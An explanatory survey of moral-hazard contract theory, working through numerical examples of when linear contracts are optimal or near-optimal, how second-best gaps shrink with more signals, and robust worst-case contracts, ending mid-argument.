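# When linear contracts are near-optimal in moral hazard, and how fast second-best contracts approach the first-best

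## What do first-best, second-best and linear contract mean?

Moral hazard is the problem of paying for work that the payer cannot see. One party, the agent, takes an action that requires effort on behalf of another, the principal. The principal observes only signals of the action, such as output, inspection results or customer reviews, and can base pay only on those signals. A contract is the rule, set in advance, that turns the signals into pay. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) starts from a long-standing puzzle. Textbook models yield complicated optimal contracts, but employers tend to use simple ones, such as a salary plus commission or a bonus for reaching a target. One way to judge a simple contract is to compare the principal's result under it with the result if the action were visible, and to see how fast the difference shrinks as signals accumulate.

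In one of their examples, a factory worker assembles a widget, and an automated quality-control system scans it n times for errors. In another, an instructor teaches a course, and the reviews of n students imperfectly reflect the instructor's effort. In both cases the agent acts once, and that action generates many signals.

Suppose the worker in the widget case can either take care, at a personal cost worth 1, or rush, at no cost. A careful widget passes a scan with probability 0.8 and a rushed one with probability 0.4. For now, there is a single scan. A widget that passes sells for 10 and one that fails is worth nothing, so the factory's average revenue per widget is 8 if the worker takes care and 4 if the worker rushes. A pass suggests care but doesn't prove it, because 40% of rushed widgets also pass.

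### The model

The agent takes an action a at a cost c(a) and receives pay w. The agent's payoff is u(w) − c(a), where u(w) is the agent's utility from pay. The principal's payoff is v(a) − w, where v(a) is the expected value of the action to the principal. The principal is risk-neutral and cares only about the average payoff. Two constraints limit the contracts the principal can offer.

- Individual rationality (IR): the agent must expect at least the value of refusing, U₀. In symbols, E[u(w) | a] − c(a) ≥ U₀.
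- Incentive compatibility (IC): the intended action a must be at least as good for the agent as every alternative a′. In symbols, E[u(w) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(w) | a′] − c(a′).

The first-best is the action and pay rule that maximise v(a) − E[w] subject only to the IR constraint. The principal faces this problem when the action is visible and a court can enforce a contract that names it. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average wage in return for certainty, so the principal offers a flat wage just large enough for the agent to accept. That wage is h(c(a) + U₀), where h is the inverse of u and gives the amount of money that yields a given utility.

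The second-best solves the same problem with IC added. The principal now chooses only the pay rule, and the agent chooses the action in response. A flat wage no longer works in the factory because the worker would rush and still collect it, so pay has to vary with the scan.

The gap is the first-best payoff minus the payoff under a given contract. It cannot be negative, because the second-best problem adds a constraint to the first-best problem. Restricting the principal to a simple class of contracts can only widen the gap.

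The textbook manuscript *The Theory of Incentives I* (Laffont and Martimort, 2001) uses h(u) = u + ru²/2, which allows an exact calculation. Here r measures the agent's aversion to risk, and this example sets r = 0.5 and U₀ = 0.

1. In the first-best, the worker needs utility 1 to cover the cost of care, so the flat wage is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.
2. In the second-best, care raises the chance of a pass by 0.4, so the utilities after a pass and a fail must differ by 1/0.4 = 2.5 for care to be worth its cost.
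3. Those utilities must also average 1 under care. The solution is 1.5 after a pass and −1 after a fail.
4. In money, these are a payment of 2.0625 and a charge of 0.75. The average wage is 0.8 × 2.0625 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 1.5.

The factory earns 8 − 1.25 = 6.75 in the first-best and 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 in the second-best. The gap of 0.25 is entirely a risk premium, extra average pay that compensates the worker for uncertainty. In general, let p be the chance of a pass under care, Δ the amount by which care raises that chance, and c the cost of care. Laffont and Martimort's formula for the gap is then r·c²·p(1 − p)/(2Δ²). Noisier scans widen the gap. For a given p, the gap is inversely proportional to Δ², so it shrinks when scans better distinguish care from rushing.

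When the agent has more than two actions to choose from, hidden effort can distort the effort level as well as the wage. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmstrom (1979) analyses a machine repairman whose effort a sets the expected time before the machine breaks down. The machine earns 1 per unit of running time, and the repairman's payoff from a wage w is 2√w − a². Holmstrom maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' payoffs rather than fixing the agent's outside option. When the repairman's payoff carries half the weight of the principal's, the first-best is effort 1 and a flat wage of 1/4. In the second-best, effort falls to 1/2, the wage for running time x becomes (x + 1/2)²/4, and the weighted sum drops from 3/4 to 9/16. Because this optimal wage is quadratic in running time, a linear contract would reduce the weighted sum further.

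Frick and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the action that the principal wants and comparing only the cost of inducing it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies the pay of people who label data for language models, treats both this version and the one in which the principal also chooses the action. The principal's payoff with a fixed action cannot exceed the second-best payoff, because a principal who is free to change the action may prefer one that costs less to induce.

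### Linear and binary contracts

A linear contract pays a fixed amount plus a constant rate times measured performance. If output is q, pay is w = α + βq, where α is the salary, which can be negative, and β is the rate. A binary contract has only two pay levels, typically a base wage and a bonus for passing a test. If the system scans each widget 20 times, paying 0.1 per pass is linear, and paying 2 for 14 or more passes is binary. With a single pass-or-fail scan, any contract is both linear and binary, because it has two pay levels and a straight line runs through any two points.

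The word "linear" has two uses in this literature, and results about one need not carry over to the other.

In computer science, and in much of the economics of robust contracts, a linear contract pays the agent a constant share of output, with no fixed payment. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, define it as paying a fraction between 0 and 1 of the principal's reward. For example, a brand might pay a social media influencer a tenth of the profit from a sponsored post. Linear contracts are a narrow class because a single number, the share, determines each one.

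In work on large numbers of signals, a linear contract sets a payment for each signal separately, then adds the payments up or, as Liu and colleagues do, averages them. The payment for a signal can be any function of that signal. Suppose a university pays an instructor nothing for a review of one to three stars, 2 for four stars and 10 for five. This contract is linear even though pay is not proportional to the average number of stars, because the payment for each review doesn't depend on the other reviews. A bonus for an average above four stars is not linear, because the effect of one good review on pay depends on all the others. With only one signal, every contract is linear, so the restriction matters only when there are two or more.

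### Risk aversion, limited liability and the case with neither

Hidden action creates a gap between the first-best and the second-best when the agent dislikes risk or pay has a floor, but not on its own.

A risk-averse agent has a utility function u that flattens as pay rises, so the agent values an uncertain wage less than receiving its average for certain. *Moral Hazard*, a set of lecture notes by Georgiadis, compares two extreme contracts. A flat wage insures the agent fully but gives no reason to work, while selling the agent the output for a flat fee gives full incentives but no insurance. The principal must compromise between them, and so pays the agent a risk premium for bearing some of the risk. More signals lower this premium because an average of many signals varies less than a single signal. Under linear contracts, the gap between the second-best and the first-best eventually shrinks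 in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of signals.

Now suppose the worker is risk-neutral, meaning u(w) = w, and the factory can charge the worker any amount. The factory can then sell the widget to the worker in advance for a fee of 7, and the worker keeps the revenue.

- With care, the worker expects 8 − 7 − 1 = 0, which just matches the outside option.
- By rushing, the worker expects 4 − 7 = −3.

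The worker accepts and takes care, and the factory gets 7 for certain. Its first-best payoff is also 7, since the flat wage for a risk-neutral worker is 1. This linear contract, which pays the worker revenue minus 7, therefore reaches the first-best with a single scan. In general, an agent who keeps the whole return x and pays a fee F maximises E[x | a] − c(a) − F. The fee does not depend on the action, so the agent picks the action with the largest total surplus, and F transfers that surplus to the principal.

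*Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (Harris and Raviv, 1979) proves the stronger result that observing the action brings no gain when the agent is risk-neutral. Let k be the principal's average share under any contract, even one that depends on the action itself. Suppose a new contract gives the principal a fixed k and the agent the rest of the payoff. The principal is no worse off, because a certain k is at least as good as a risky share with the same average. The agent is no worse off either, because they could repeat the old action and earn the same average pay.

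Sometimes the principal cannot sell the return, because its value is internal to the business or hard to trace to one agent. Liu and colleagues show that a linear contract based only on the signals does as well as selling it. Let X be the share of n inspections passed and p(a) the probability of passing one. Under pay α + βX, a risk-neutral agent weighs expected pay, α + βp(a), against the cost of effort, c(a), so n does not affect the agent's choice. The principal sets β = c′(a*)/p′(a*), where a* is the first-best effort and the primes denote rates of change, and then sets α so that the agent is just willing to accept. For example, let p(a) = (1 + a)/2, c(a) = a²/2, a* = 0.6 and U₀ = 0. Then β is 1.2 and α is −0.78. Expected pay is −0.78 + 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.18, exactly the cost of the effort. One evaluation sample is therefore enough when the agent is risk-neutral, as Liu, Cai and colleagues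 (2025) remark in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*.

All these solutions rely on negative pay. In the sale of the widget, the worker loses the fee of 7 whenever the scan fails. A gentler scheme, in which the factory pays 1.5 for a pass and charges 1 for a fail, still includes a charge. Limited liability rules out such charges by setting a minimum on pay. If the minimum is zero, the factory must offer 2.5 for a pass to keep the same incentive. It then pays 2 on average for effort worth 1, which leaves the worker an information rent of 1. *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) contains a similar result for an agent who runs experiments: the principal captures the entire first-best surplus if effort is contractible, or if the agent can pay for the project up front.

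A share-of-output contract has no fixed fee by definition. An agent with a share of 1 chooses the action with the largest surplus, but the principal keeps nothing. A gap from the first-best can therefore remain under these contracts even when the agent is risk-neutral.

### Rates and the meanings of "near-optimal"

Three symbols describe how a gap shrinks as the number of signals, n, grows. For large n, a gap is O(1/n) if it is at most some constant times 1/n, Ω(1/n) if it is at least some positive constant times 1/n, and Θ(1/n) if both hold. For example, a gap of 3/n + 5/n² is Θ(1/n), because multiplying it by n gives 3 + 5/n, which approaches 3. This gap is 0.35 at n = 10, 0.0305 at n = 100 and 0.003005 at n = 1,000, so ten times as many signals reduce it to about a tenth. If the gap were Θ(1/√n), reducing it to a tenth would take about a hundred times as many signals.

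Four quantities are easy to confuse, partly because authors reuse letters; Dütting and colleagues, for instance, write n for the number of actions.

- n is the number of measurements of one agent's work, such as scans of one widget.
- K is the number of actions open to the agent. In the factory K = 2; for effort on a continuous scale it is infinite.
- T is the number of periods, in each of which the agent can choose afresh.
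- s is the number of past observations that the principal uses to choose a contract.

For example, a factory chooses a bonus scheme after studying 1,000 earlier widgets (s = 1,000). Under that scheme, a worker makes one widget a day for 250 days (T = 250), and each widget is scanned 20 times (n = 20).

The term "near-optimal" is even looser. Some authors prove that a linear contract is exactly optimal under special conditions. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, restates a 2015 theorem of this kind by the economist Gabriel Carroll, in which the principal knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the best guaranteed profit. *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard* (2025) derives exactly optimal contracts made of straight segments rather than a single line.

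Computer scientists more often prove that the best linear contract earns the principal at least some fraction of what the best contract of any form earns. A factor of 2 means that the linear contract earns at least half as much. Such a guarantee holds for every problem in a class, even when the sample is small.

A contract class is rate-optimal if, as n grows, its gap shrinks at the same order as that of the best possible contract. Frick and colleagues find that binary contracts are rate-optimal when K is finite and that linear contracts are far from it, whereas Liu and colleagues find that linear contracts are rate-optimal when effort is continuous. A rate-optimal contract can still have a gap several times larger than the best contract's, since gaps of 10/n and 1/n have the same order. Liu and colleagues note that they prove linear contracts optimal only in rate, not in the constant. A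 guaranteed fraction of the first-best payoff also doesn't imply a good rate. A contract that always earned 90 per cent of that payoff would satisfy a computer scientist's guarantee, but its gap would never close.

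## When is a linear contract exactly optimal?

The standard model of hidden effort rarely yields a linear contract. Linear pay is optimal in more cases when the agent can do more than choose a single level of effort, for example by slowing down after reaching a target, gambling with output, or taking an action the principal did not foresee.

### The textbook formula

Let f(x | a) be the probability density of output x when effort is a, and let f_a(x | a) be its derivative with respect to a. To find the best contract, consider giving the agent slightly more utility after a particular output x.

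1. An extra unit of utility costs the principal 1/u′(w) in money, and the chance of having to pay it is proportional to f.
2. The extra utility makes the contract more attractive to accept, again in proportion to f. Let λ be the value to the principal of relaxing the IR constraint in this way.
3. It also changes the reward for working slightly harder, in proportion to f_a. Let μ be the value of relaxing the IC constraint.

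At the optimum the cost equals the benefit, so f/u′(w) = λf + μf_a. Dividing by f gives the formula that Holmstrom published in 1979, here for a risk-neutral principal:

1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x | a)/f(x | a)

Statisticians call the last ratio the score. The score is positive if a little more effort would make output x more likely, and negative if it would make x less likely. Pay therefore depends on how strongly an output suggests effort, not on how much the output is worth. Holmström (2016) points out in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that pay can even fall as output rises. Suppose output clusters around one level in bad times and a higher level in good times. A result just below the good-times cluster suggests that times were good and the agent slacked, so the agent may be paid less for it than for a lower result just above the bad-times cluster.

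The repairman's optimal wage is quadratic because of how the formula combines the score with the utility from pay. Running time x is exponentially distributed with mean a, so the score, (x − a)/a², is linear in x. The utility from pay is 2√w, so 1/u′(w) is √w. The formula makes √w linear in x, so w is quadratic in x. If the repairman's utility were log w instead, 1/u′(w) would be w and pay would be linear.

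Azevedo and Wolff apply this reasoning to many cases in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*. Their agent starts with some wealth, has utility over total wealth W, and cannot receive negative pay. The table shows how the shape of pay depends on utility when the score is linear in output and the limit on pay does not bind, where z is λ + μ × score.

| Utility | Agent's total wealth under the optimal contract | Shape of pay |
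|---|---|---|
| 2√W | z² | Curves upwards |
| log W | z | Straight |
| −1/W | √z | Curves downwards |
| −exp(−rW)/r | (log z)/r | Curves downwards |

The score is linear in output for the normal, Poisson, exponential, geometric, binomial and gamma distributions. For the lognormal, it depends on the logarithm of output, so it is not linear. For Student's t distribution, it rises and then falls back towards zero, because an extreme result is more likely to be due to chance than to effort.

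With log utility and a linear score, the optimal contract pays nothing up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line, like a stock option. The contract is linear throughout only if the line stays above zero at the lowest possible output, as in some of the Poisson examples Azevedo and Wolff compute.

The formula also accounts only for small changes in effort, but an agent who earns nothing for mediocre results may prefer to give up altogether. In Azevedo and Wolff's main example, output has a standard deviation of $50,000 and the agent starts with $50,000. When the agent's outside option is worth −$1,000, the formula fails and the optimal contract is visibly nonlinear. The formula works for all the positive outside options they plot.

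These results require a particular utility function paired with a particular family of distributions. Piece rates are common across very different kinds of work, and Holmström concludes that similar likelihoods of output cannot explain this.

The problem is worse in an example by James Mirrlees, which Holmström retells. Suppose output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 1 if the agent works and 0 if the agent shirks. Working lowers the agent's utility by one unit. The principal pays a flat wage but imposes a penalty if output falls below a cutoff.

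- With a cutoff of −1, a worker falls short 2.3% of the time and a shirker 15.9% of the time. A penalty of 7.4 units of utility is enough to deter shirking, and a worker expects to lose 0.17 units to it.
- With a cutoff of −3, a worker falls short about 3 times in 100,000 and a shirker 135 times. The penalty must rise to 759, but a worker expects to lose only 0.024.

As the cutoff falls further, the expected loss approaches zero and the principal's payoff approaches the first-best. This requires the agent's utility to have no lower bound, so that penalties can grow without limit. No linear contract can do as well, even in this textbook case of effort plus normal noise.

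### Effort that adjusts as results arrive

Mirrlees's scheme works because the agent chooses effort once and cannot adjust it later. An agent who could watch output accumulate would stop working once it was safely above the cutoff. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, study an agent who can adjust effort as output accumulates.

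In the simplest version, a salesperson makes either one sale or none in each of T periods, and chooses effort each period after seeing the earlier results. The principal pays at the end and can base pay on the whole record, including the order of the sales. The salesperson has constant absolute risk aversion, with utility −exp(−r(w − c)), where w is total pay, c is the total cost of effort in money and r measures risk aversion, so wealth doesn't affect their attitude to a given gamble. We can find the optimal contract by working backwards from the last period.

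1. Before the last period, the record so far has already earned the salesperson some net amount m. Because exp(−r(m + y)) = exp(−rm) × exp(−ry), this amount only multiplies the utility from the last period's net gain y by a constant. It changes neither the salesperson's preferred effort nor the cost of compensating for risk. The principal therefore faces the same problem after every record, and the best bonus for a sale is always the same.
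2. The last period is now worth a fixed amount to each side, whatever happened earlier. The period before it can be treated as if it stood alone, and the same bonus is best there too.
3. Repeating the argument back to the first period gives total pay equal to a base wage plus a fixed bonus for each sale.

A sales target shows what can go wrong when a contract isn't linear. Suppose a firm pays 1,000 for reaching ten sales in a month. On the last day, a salesperson with nine sales gains 1,000 from one more, while colleagues with four and ten sales gain nothing from one more. A commission of 100 per sale would give all three the same incentive to make another sale.

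The argument requires identical periods as well as constant risk aversion. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu, 2022) cites earlier work in which the optimal contract is nonlinear because the technology changes over time.

The result also establishes only that pay is linear in the number of times each outcome occurs, and not necessarily in profit, as Hellwig and Schmidt (2001) stress in *Discrete-Time Approximations of the Holmström-Milgrom Brownian-Motion Model of Intertemporal Incentive Provision*. Suppose each period's profit can be 0, 1 or 2, and the best payments for these outcomes are 0, 3 and 4. The agent then earns 6 for two periods with a profit of 1, but only 4 for one period with a profit of 0 and one with a profit of 2, although total profit is the same. The contract is linear in the broader sense, with a separate payment for each signal.

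For the optimal contract to be linear in profit itself, the principal must observe less. Holmstrom and Milgrom obtain this result in continuous time, where the agent controls the drift of a randomly moving total and the principal sees only that total. Hellwig and Schmidt study a version with discrete periods, in which the principal sees only the final profit and the agent can secretly destroy some of it. A contract linear in profit is then approximately optimal when the periods are short.

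Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute these results partly to the agent's wide choice of strategies, which makes complicated contracts easy to exploit. Hellwig and Schmidt reply that manipulating information plays no role in the model with separate periods, or in the continuous model when the principal sees everything. In those cases the backward argument is enough to explain the results, because the same problem recurs and past earnings do not affect it.

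Once pay is linear in the total, the best rate β is easy to calculate. Let output x be effort a plus normal noise with variance σ², and let pay be α + βx.

1. The agent values the contract at α + βa − c(a) − rβ²σ²/2, where the last term is the risk premium.
2. The agent raises effort until its marginal cost equals the rate, so c′(a) = β.
3. The salary α only divides the surplus, so the principal chooses β to maximise the total, a − c(a) − rβ²σ²/2.
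4. The solution is β = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises.

Suppose c(a) = a²/2, so that c″ = 1, and rσ² = 1. The best rate is then 1/2, effort is 1/2 and the surplus is 1/4. First-best effort is 1 and the first-best surplus is 1/2. If the variance halves, the rate rises to 2/3 and the surplus to 1/3.

### Agents who gamble or shift output

A different argument for linear pay needs only one period. In *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) consider an agent who can add risk to output at no cost, without changing its average. A fund manager could do this by placing fair bets with clients' money.

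Such an agent can profit from any stretch of a contract where pay curves upwards. Suppose output ranges from 0 to 200 and the agent keeps everything above 100. An agent about to deliver 100 would earn nothing. The agent could stake that output on a fair coin toss for 0 or 200 and earn 100 half the time, or 50 on average. Similar bets are available at every output, so a risk-neutral agent can turn this contract into one that pays half of output on average. The principal might as well offer half of output and avoid the gambling.

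A contract deters the agent from gambling only if the agent's utility from pay never curves upwards as output rises. When the agent is risk-neutral and pay has a floor, the principal would want to concentrate pay on the best results if not for this limit. The limit therefore binds, and Barron and colleagues show that a linear contract maximises profit. When the agent is risk-averse, the limit may bind at only some outputs, and the optimal contract need not be linear.

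If the same agent could not gamble, the optimal contract could be very different. Poblete and Spulber (2011) show that for a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, it is either a capped bonus or a debt contract, depending on how the return to incentives varies with luck. Under a debt contract, the principal takes output up to a fixed sum and the agent keeps the rest. The agent's pay therefore bends upward at that sum, which would give an agent who could gamble a reason to do so.

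Georgiadis, Barron and Swinkels connect the theory to the financial crisis. They quote Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, who said in 2009 that pay practices at some banks had encouraged excessive risk-taking and contributed to losses.

Barron and colleagues extend the argument to agents who can move output between periods, as salespeople do when their pay depends on a target. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who is far short of the target, or who has already met it, may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. Holmström describes this behaviour as common, citing Healy (1985) and a study by Oyer (1998) of fiscal year ends and seasonal patterns in business. A target may also draw extra effort from people who are close to it, so evidence of shifting does not settle whether a firm would earn more with a commission. The comparison depends on how much of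 a late surge in sales is new business and how much was moved from another month.

Linear pay does not stop an agent from faking the performance measure. Wells Fargo, a US bank, rewarded branch managers for selling more products to existing customers, and some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The bank made about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties, according to figures Holmström cites. He also describes a school system in Atlanta where investigators found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56 schools. A constant payment per account, or per correct answer, would still reward the fraud.

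In Holmström's model of this problem, the agent can raise measured output through useful work or manipulation, but the principal values only the work. If each activity costs half the square of its effort, a rate of β produces β units of each. The surplus is β − β², which peaks at β = 1/2 even with no noise and no risk aversion. The remedy in this case is a lower rate. Changing the shape of the contract doesn't help, because the principal can't tell the two activities apart from measured output.

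### Actions the principal does not know about

Holmstrom and Milgrom suspected that linear contracts were popular because they work tolerably well in many circumstances. Carroll's *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) turns this idea into a theorem. In its model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be any number of others. Both sides are risk-neutral, and pay cannot be negative. The principal judges each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected profit it could produce across all action sets that include the known actions.

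Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, explain the logic with a contract that pays the agent a quarter of output. If a known action would give the agent an expected payoff of 1,500, the agent will choose another action only if it gives them at least as much. The principal receives three times as much as the agent, so the principal's expected payoff is at least 4,500.

The general formula follows the same way. Let β be the agent's share and M(β) the agent's highest payoff from a known action, after subtracting the action's cost.

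1. The agent's expected pay is at least M(β), because the cost of an action cannot be negative.
2. Expected output is therefore at least M(β)/β.
3. The principal keeps a fraction 1 − β, so the guarantee is (1 − β)M(β)/β, as Kambhampati, Toikka and Vohra (2024), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, derive for cases where M(β) is positive.

The principal cannot count on more than this, since the agent might have a costless action whose expected output is exactly M(β)/β.

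Suppose a landowner knows that a farmer can grow a crop worth 100 at a cost to the farmer of 4. Some other crop could yield up to 200 in a good year. A share of 0.05 makes the known crop worth growing for the farmer and would leave the landowner with 95 if the farmer grows it. But the farmer's payoff from that crop would be only 1, so the guarantee is 0.95 × 1/0.05 = 19. With a share of 0.2, the farmer's payoff is 16 and the guarantee rises to 0.8 × 16/0.2 = 64, the highest that any fixed share can achieve here. In general, for one known action with output y₀ and cost c₀, the best share is √(c₀/y₀) and the guarantee is (√y₀ − √c₀)².

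Now suppose the farmer instead keeps everything above 80. The known crop still pays the farmer 20, or 16 after costs. However, the farmer might also have a costless speculative crop that is worth 200 with probability 2/15 and nothing otherwise. On average, this crop would also leave the farmer with 120 × 2/15 = 16, but the landowner would receive only 80 × 2/15, or about 10.7.

Kambhampati and colleagues use linear programming to show that a linear contract can match or improve on any other contract. Let w(y) be any contract and M the agent's best known payoff under it.

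1. The worst case determines two numbers, k and d, neither of them negative, such that y − w(y) ≥ k·w(y) − d at every output y. The agent expects to be paid at least M, so the principal expects at least kM − d. This is the contract's guarantee.
2. Rearranging gives w(y) ≤ (y + d)/(1 + k). The right-hand side is a straight line that never falls below the original contract.
3. Suppose the principal pays according to this line instead. The agent's best known payoff cannot fall, and the inequality in the first step still holds, so the guarantee is at least as high as before.
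4. The line includes a fixed payment of d/(1 + k). Removing it doesn't affect the agent's choice of action and saves the principal money. What remains is a share of 1/(1 + k).

For the farmer who keeps everything above 80, k is 2/3 and d is 0. The line is a share of 0.6, which guarantees 0.4 × 56/0.6, or about 37.3. That already improves on 10.7, and lowering the share to 0.2 raises the guarantee to 64. By the theorem, no single contract does better than the best share, here 0.2, but others can tie with it. For example, if the known crop is always worth exactly 100, a bonus of 20 for producing at least 100 also guarantees 64.

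This result requires limited liability. Walton and Carroll note that if payments could be negative and the agent could refuse the contract, selling the output to the agent would again be best.

### Supervisors, teams and random shares

Many principals deal with a firm or a team rather than one person. Walton and Carroll show that a linear contract still gives the best guarantee if the other side's behaviour has two properties, richness and responsiveness. Richness means that a sufficiently wide range of responses to each contract is possible. Responsiveness means that responses change with the contract as if the other side were one risk-neutral person trying to maximise expected pay.

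They apply these conditions to a principal who hires a supervisor, who in turn hires a worker. A linear contract is optimal for the principal if the supervisor knows everything the worker can do. It is also optimal if the supervisor may know more than the principal but fears further unknown actions, and so chooses the worker's contract to maximize its own guaranteed payoff. If the supervisor chooses this way but always knows exactly as much as the principal, responsiveness fails and a nonlinear contract can be better.

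The conditions also cover some teams, including one whose members automatically split a joint payment equally. If the principal knows the same things in each case, the guarantee is highest when the principal hires the worker directly, lower with a fully informed supervisor, and lowest with a partly informed one.

The principal can raise the guarantee by drawing the agent's share at random and revealing it before the agent chooses an action. In a later paper with the same title as the 2024 one, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove that the contracts in such a lottery should still be linear, and they find the best lottery. Randomizing helps because the same actions are available whichever share is drawn. An action that would hurt the principal under one share may, under another, do less harm or keep the agent from choosing a worse action.

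In the best lottery, shares range from zero to some maximum b, and the probability density of each share β is proportional to 1/(1 − β). Larger shares are more likely, which exactly offsets the smaller fraction of output that the principal keeps, so the principal's expected profit depends only on the average output across these shares. Expected output is also the rate at which the agent's payoff grows with the share, and that payoff must reach at least M(b). The guarantee is therefore M(b)/(−ln(1 − b)), and the principal chooses b to maximise it.

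For the farmer, the best lottery has a maximum share of about 0.27 and guarantees 23/0.315, or about 73, compared with 64 for a fixed share. The proportional gain can be arbitrarily large, though the guarantee may still be small. If growing the crop cost the farmer 99 instead of 4, the lottery would raise the guarantee from about 0.0025 to 0.13, out of a possible surplus of 1.

Kambhampati and colleagues also show that the principal need not commit to the lottery, and that offering the agent a menu of contracts brings no further gain. But the lottery helps only if the agent's options are settled before the draw. If the worst case can depend on the share drawn, a lottery guarantees the principal no more than the best fixed share does.

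### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A principal who prepares for every conceivable action may give up profit to guard against actions the agent cannot take. If the farmer could only grow the known crop or stay idle, the landowner could pay 4 for a crop worth 100 and keep 96. Giving the farmer a share of 0.2 would leave the landowner with 80, so the unneeded protection would cost 16.

Walton and Carroll respond that the worst case need not describe how anyone makes decisions. Many contracts are robust in some way, and the theorem shows one sense in which linear contracts are more robust than the rest. They acknowledge that this reply is weaker for their models of cautious supervisors, because the principal must then predict that the supervisor will actually reason from the worst case.

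Another complaint is that Carroll's principal never learns anything. Liu examines a principal who hires two agents in turn, such as gig workers with the same training, and sees which action the first one takes. The principal then knows that this action exists and can rule out any action the first agent would have preferred under the same contract. After a nonlinear first contract, the best second contract may also be nonlinear. But the principal gets the best overall guarantee by offering linear contracts in both periods. This result holds when the principal starts with one known action, and extends to several known actions under a condition on their costs.

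Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen also obtain linear contracts when the principal knows the average output of every action but not the rest of the output distribution. Rosenthal (2025), in *Simple Incentives and Diverse Beliefs*, goes further by assuming that the principal has definite beliefs about output and is uncertain only about what the agent believes.

In Rosenthal's examples, both sides agree that low, medium and high effort produce average outputs of 40, 80 and 120. The agent may hold any belief about how output varies around these averages, within a known range. Low effort costs the agent 0 and high effort costs 20.

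- If medium effort costs 8 and output cannot exceed 160, the best contract pays a share of 0.3. This is the smallest share that makes high effort worthwhile, since going from medium to high costs 12 and adds 40 to output. The principal is sure of 84.
- If medium effort costs only 5, a linear contract needs a share of 0.375 and leaves the principal with 75. Paying the agent everything above 80 is better, because it guarantees 80. The agent may now choose medium effort, but never has reason to prefer low effort.
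- If medium effort costs 5 and output can reach 250, the linear contract is optimal again. An agent could believe that low effort brings 250 with probability 0.16 and nothing otherwise. Keeping everything above 80 would then be worth 27.2 with low effort, compared with as little as 20 for high effort after its cost.

The second example shows that a nonlinear contract can do better than a linear one even when the principal plans for the worst case. Kambhampati and colleagues cite several other worst-case models with nonlinear optima, and Liu mentions one in which the principal knows a minimum productivity for all the unknown actions. The case for a linear contract is therefore strongest when the principal can rule out very little. Anything the principal knows about the agent's options or beliefs removes some way of exploiting a nonlinear contract, and may make such a contract worth offering.

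## How much can a linear contract lose against the best contract?

The worst-case theorems suit a principal who knows little, but one who knows exactly what each action would produce can often earn more with a nonlinear contract. Computer scientists have worked out how much more. In their standard model, a risk-neutral agent chooses among K actions, one of which costs nothing, and pay cannot be negative. The principal sees a single outcome, and a linear contract gives the agent a share β of its value. The agent breaks ties between actions in the principal's favor.

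### How effort and profit change with the share

Dütting and colleagues work through an example with three actions, which could describe a salesperson pitching to one client.

- Staying idle costs the salesperson nothing and brings no order.
- Moderate effort costs 1. It brings a small order worth 1 or a large order worth 7, with equal probability, so the average is 4.
- High effort costs 2. It brings the large order with probability 5/6 and the small one otherwise, so the average is 6.

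High effort yields the first-best payoff of 4. Under a share β, the salesperson expects 0 from staying idle, 4β − 1 from moderate effort and 6β − 2 from high effort. These payoffs are linear in β, and the salesperson chooses the effort level with the highest one.

| Share β | Salesperson's choice | Firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Idle | 0 |
| From 1/4 to just below 1/2 | Moderate effort | Falls from 3 to 2 |
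| From 1/2 to 1 | High effort | Falls from 3 to 0 |

As the agent's share rises, the firm's payoff falls while effort stays the same, because the firm is giving away more of the same output, and jumps up when effort rises. The best share is therefore either zero or a share at which the agent is just willing to switch to a costlier action. Here, shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both earn the firm 3. Setting the share slightly too low is much worse than setting it slightly too high. A share of 0.49 earns the firm 2.04, while 0.51 earns 2.94.

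In general, let action i have cost cᵢ and average output Rᵢ. The agent switches from action i − 1 to action i when the share reaches (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁). As the share rises, the agent moves to actions with higher cost, output and surplus. No share induces an action whose line is never the highest.

The best contract in the sales example pays 3 for a large order and nothing for a small one. After the cost of effort, the salesperson expects 0.5 from either moderate or high effort and chooses high effort, so the firm earns 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. High effort costs 1 more than moderate effort and raises the chance of a large order by 1/3, so the payments for the two orders must differ by at least 3 to induce it. A share of 1/2 creates the same difference but pays 3.5 and 0.5, which is 0.5 more than necessary for each order.

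The principal can find the best contract of any form by computing the cheapest way to induce each of the K actions and comparing the results. The best contract can pay less for a better outcome. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example with six outcomes, worth between 1 and 5.2, in which the best contract pays about 3.93 for an outcome worth 5, 2.04 for one worth 5.1, and nothing for one worth 5.2. A salesperson on this contract would have a reason to hide or cancel orders. The contract earns the principal 2.95, while the best linear contract has a share of zero and earns 2.01.

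### When the principal knows only averages

The payoff from a linear contract depends only on the cost and average output of each action, so a principal who knows these can calculate what any linear contract will earn without knowing how output varies around its average. Dütting and colleagues prove that no other contract guarantees the principal more than the best linear one. Unlike Carroll's principal, the principal here knows every action the agent can take. The result assumes that costlier actions produce more on average and that output can be zero.

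1. Take any contract, and draw a straight line between its payment for zero output and its payment for the highest possible output.
2. Suppose every action leads to one of these two outputs, with probabilities that match its known average. The average payment for each action then lies exactly on the line, so the contract earns no more than the line would.
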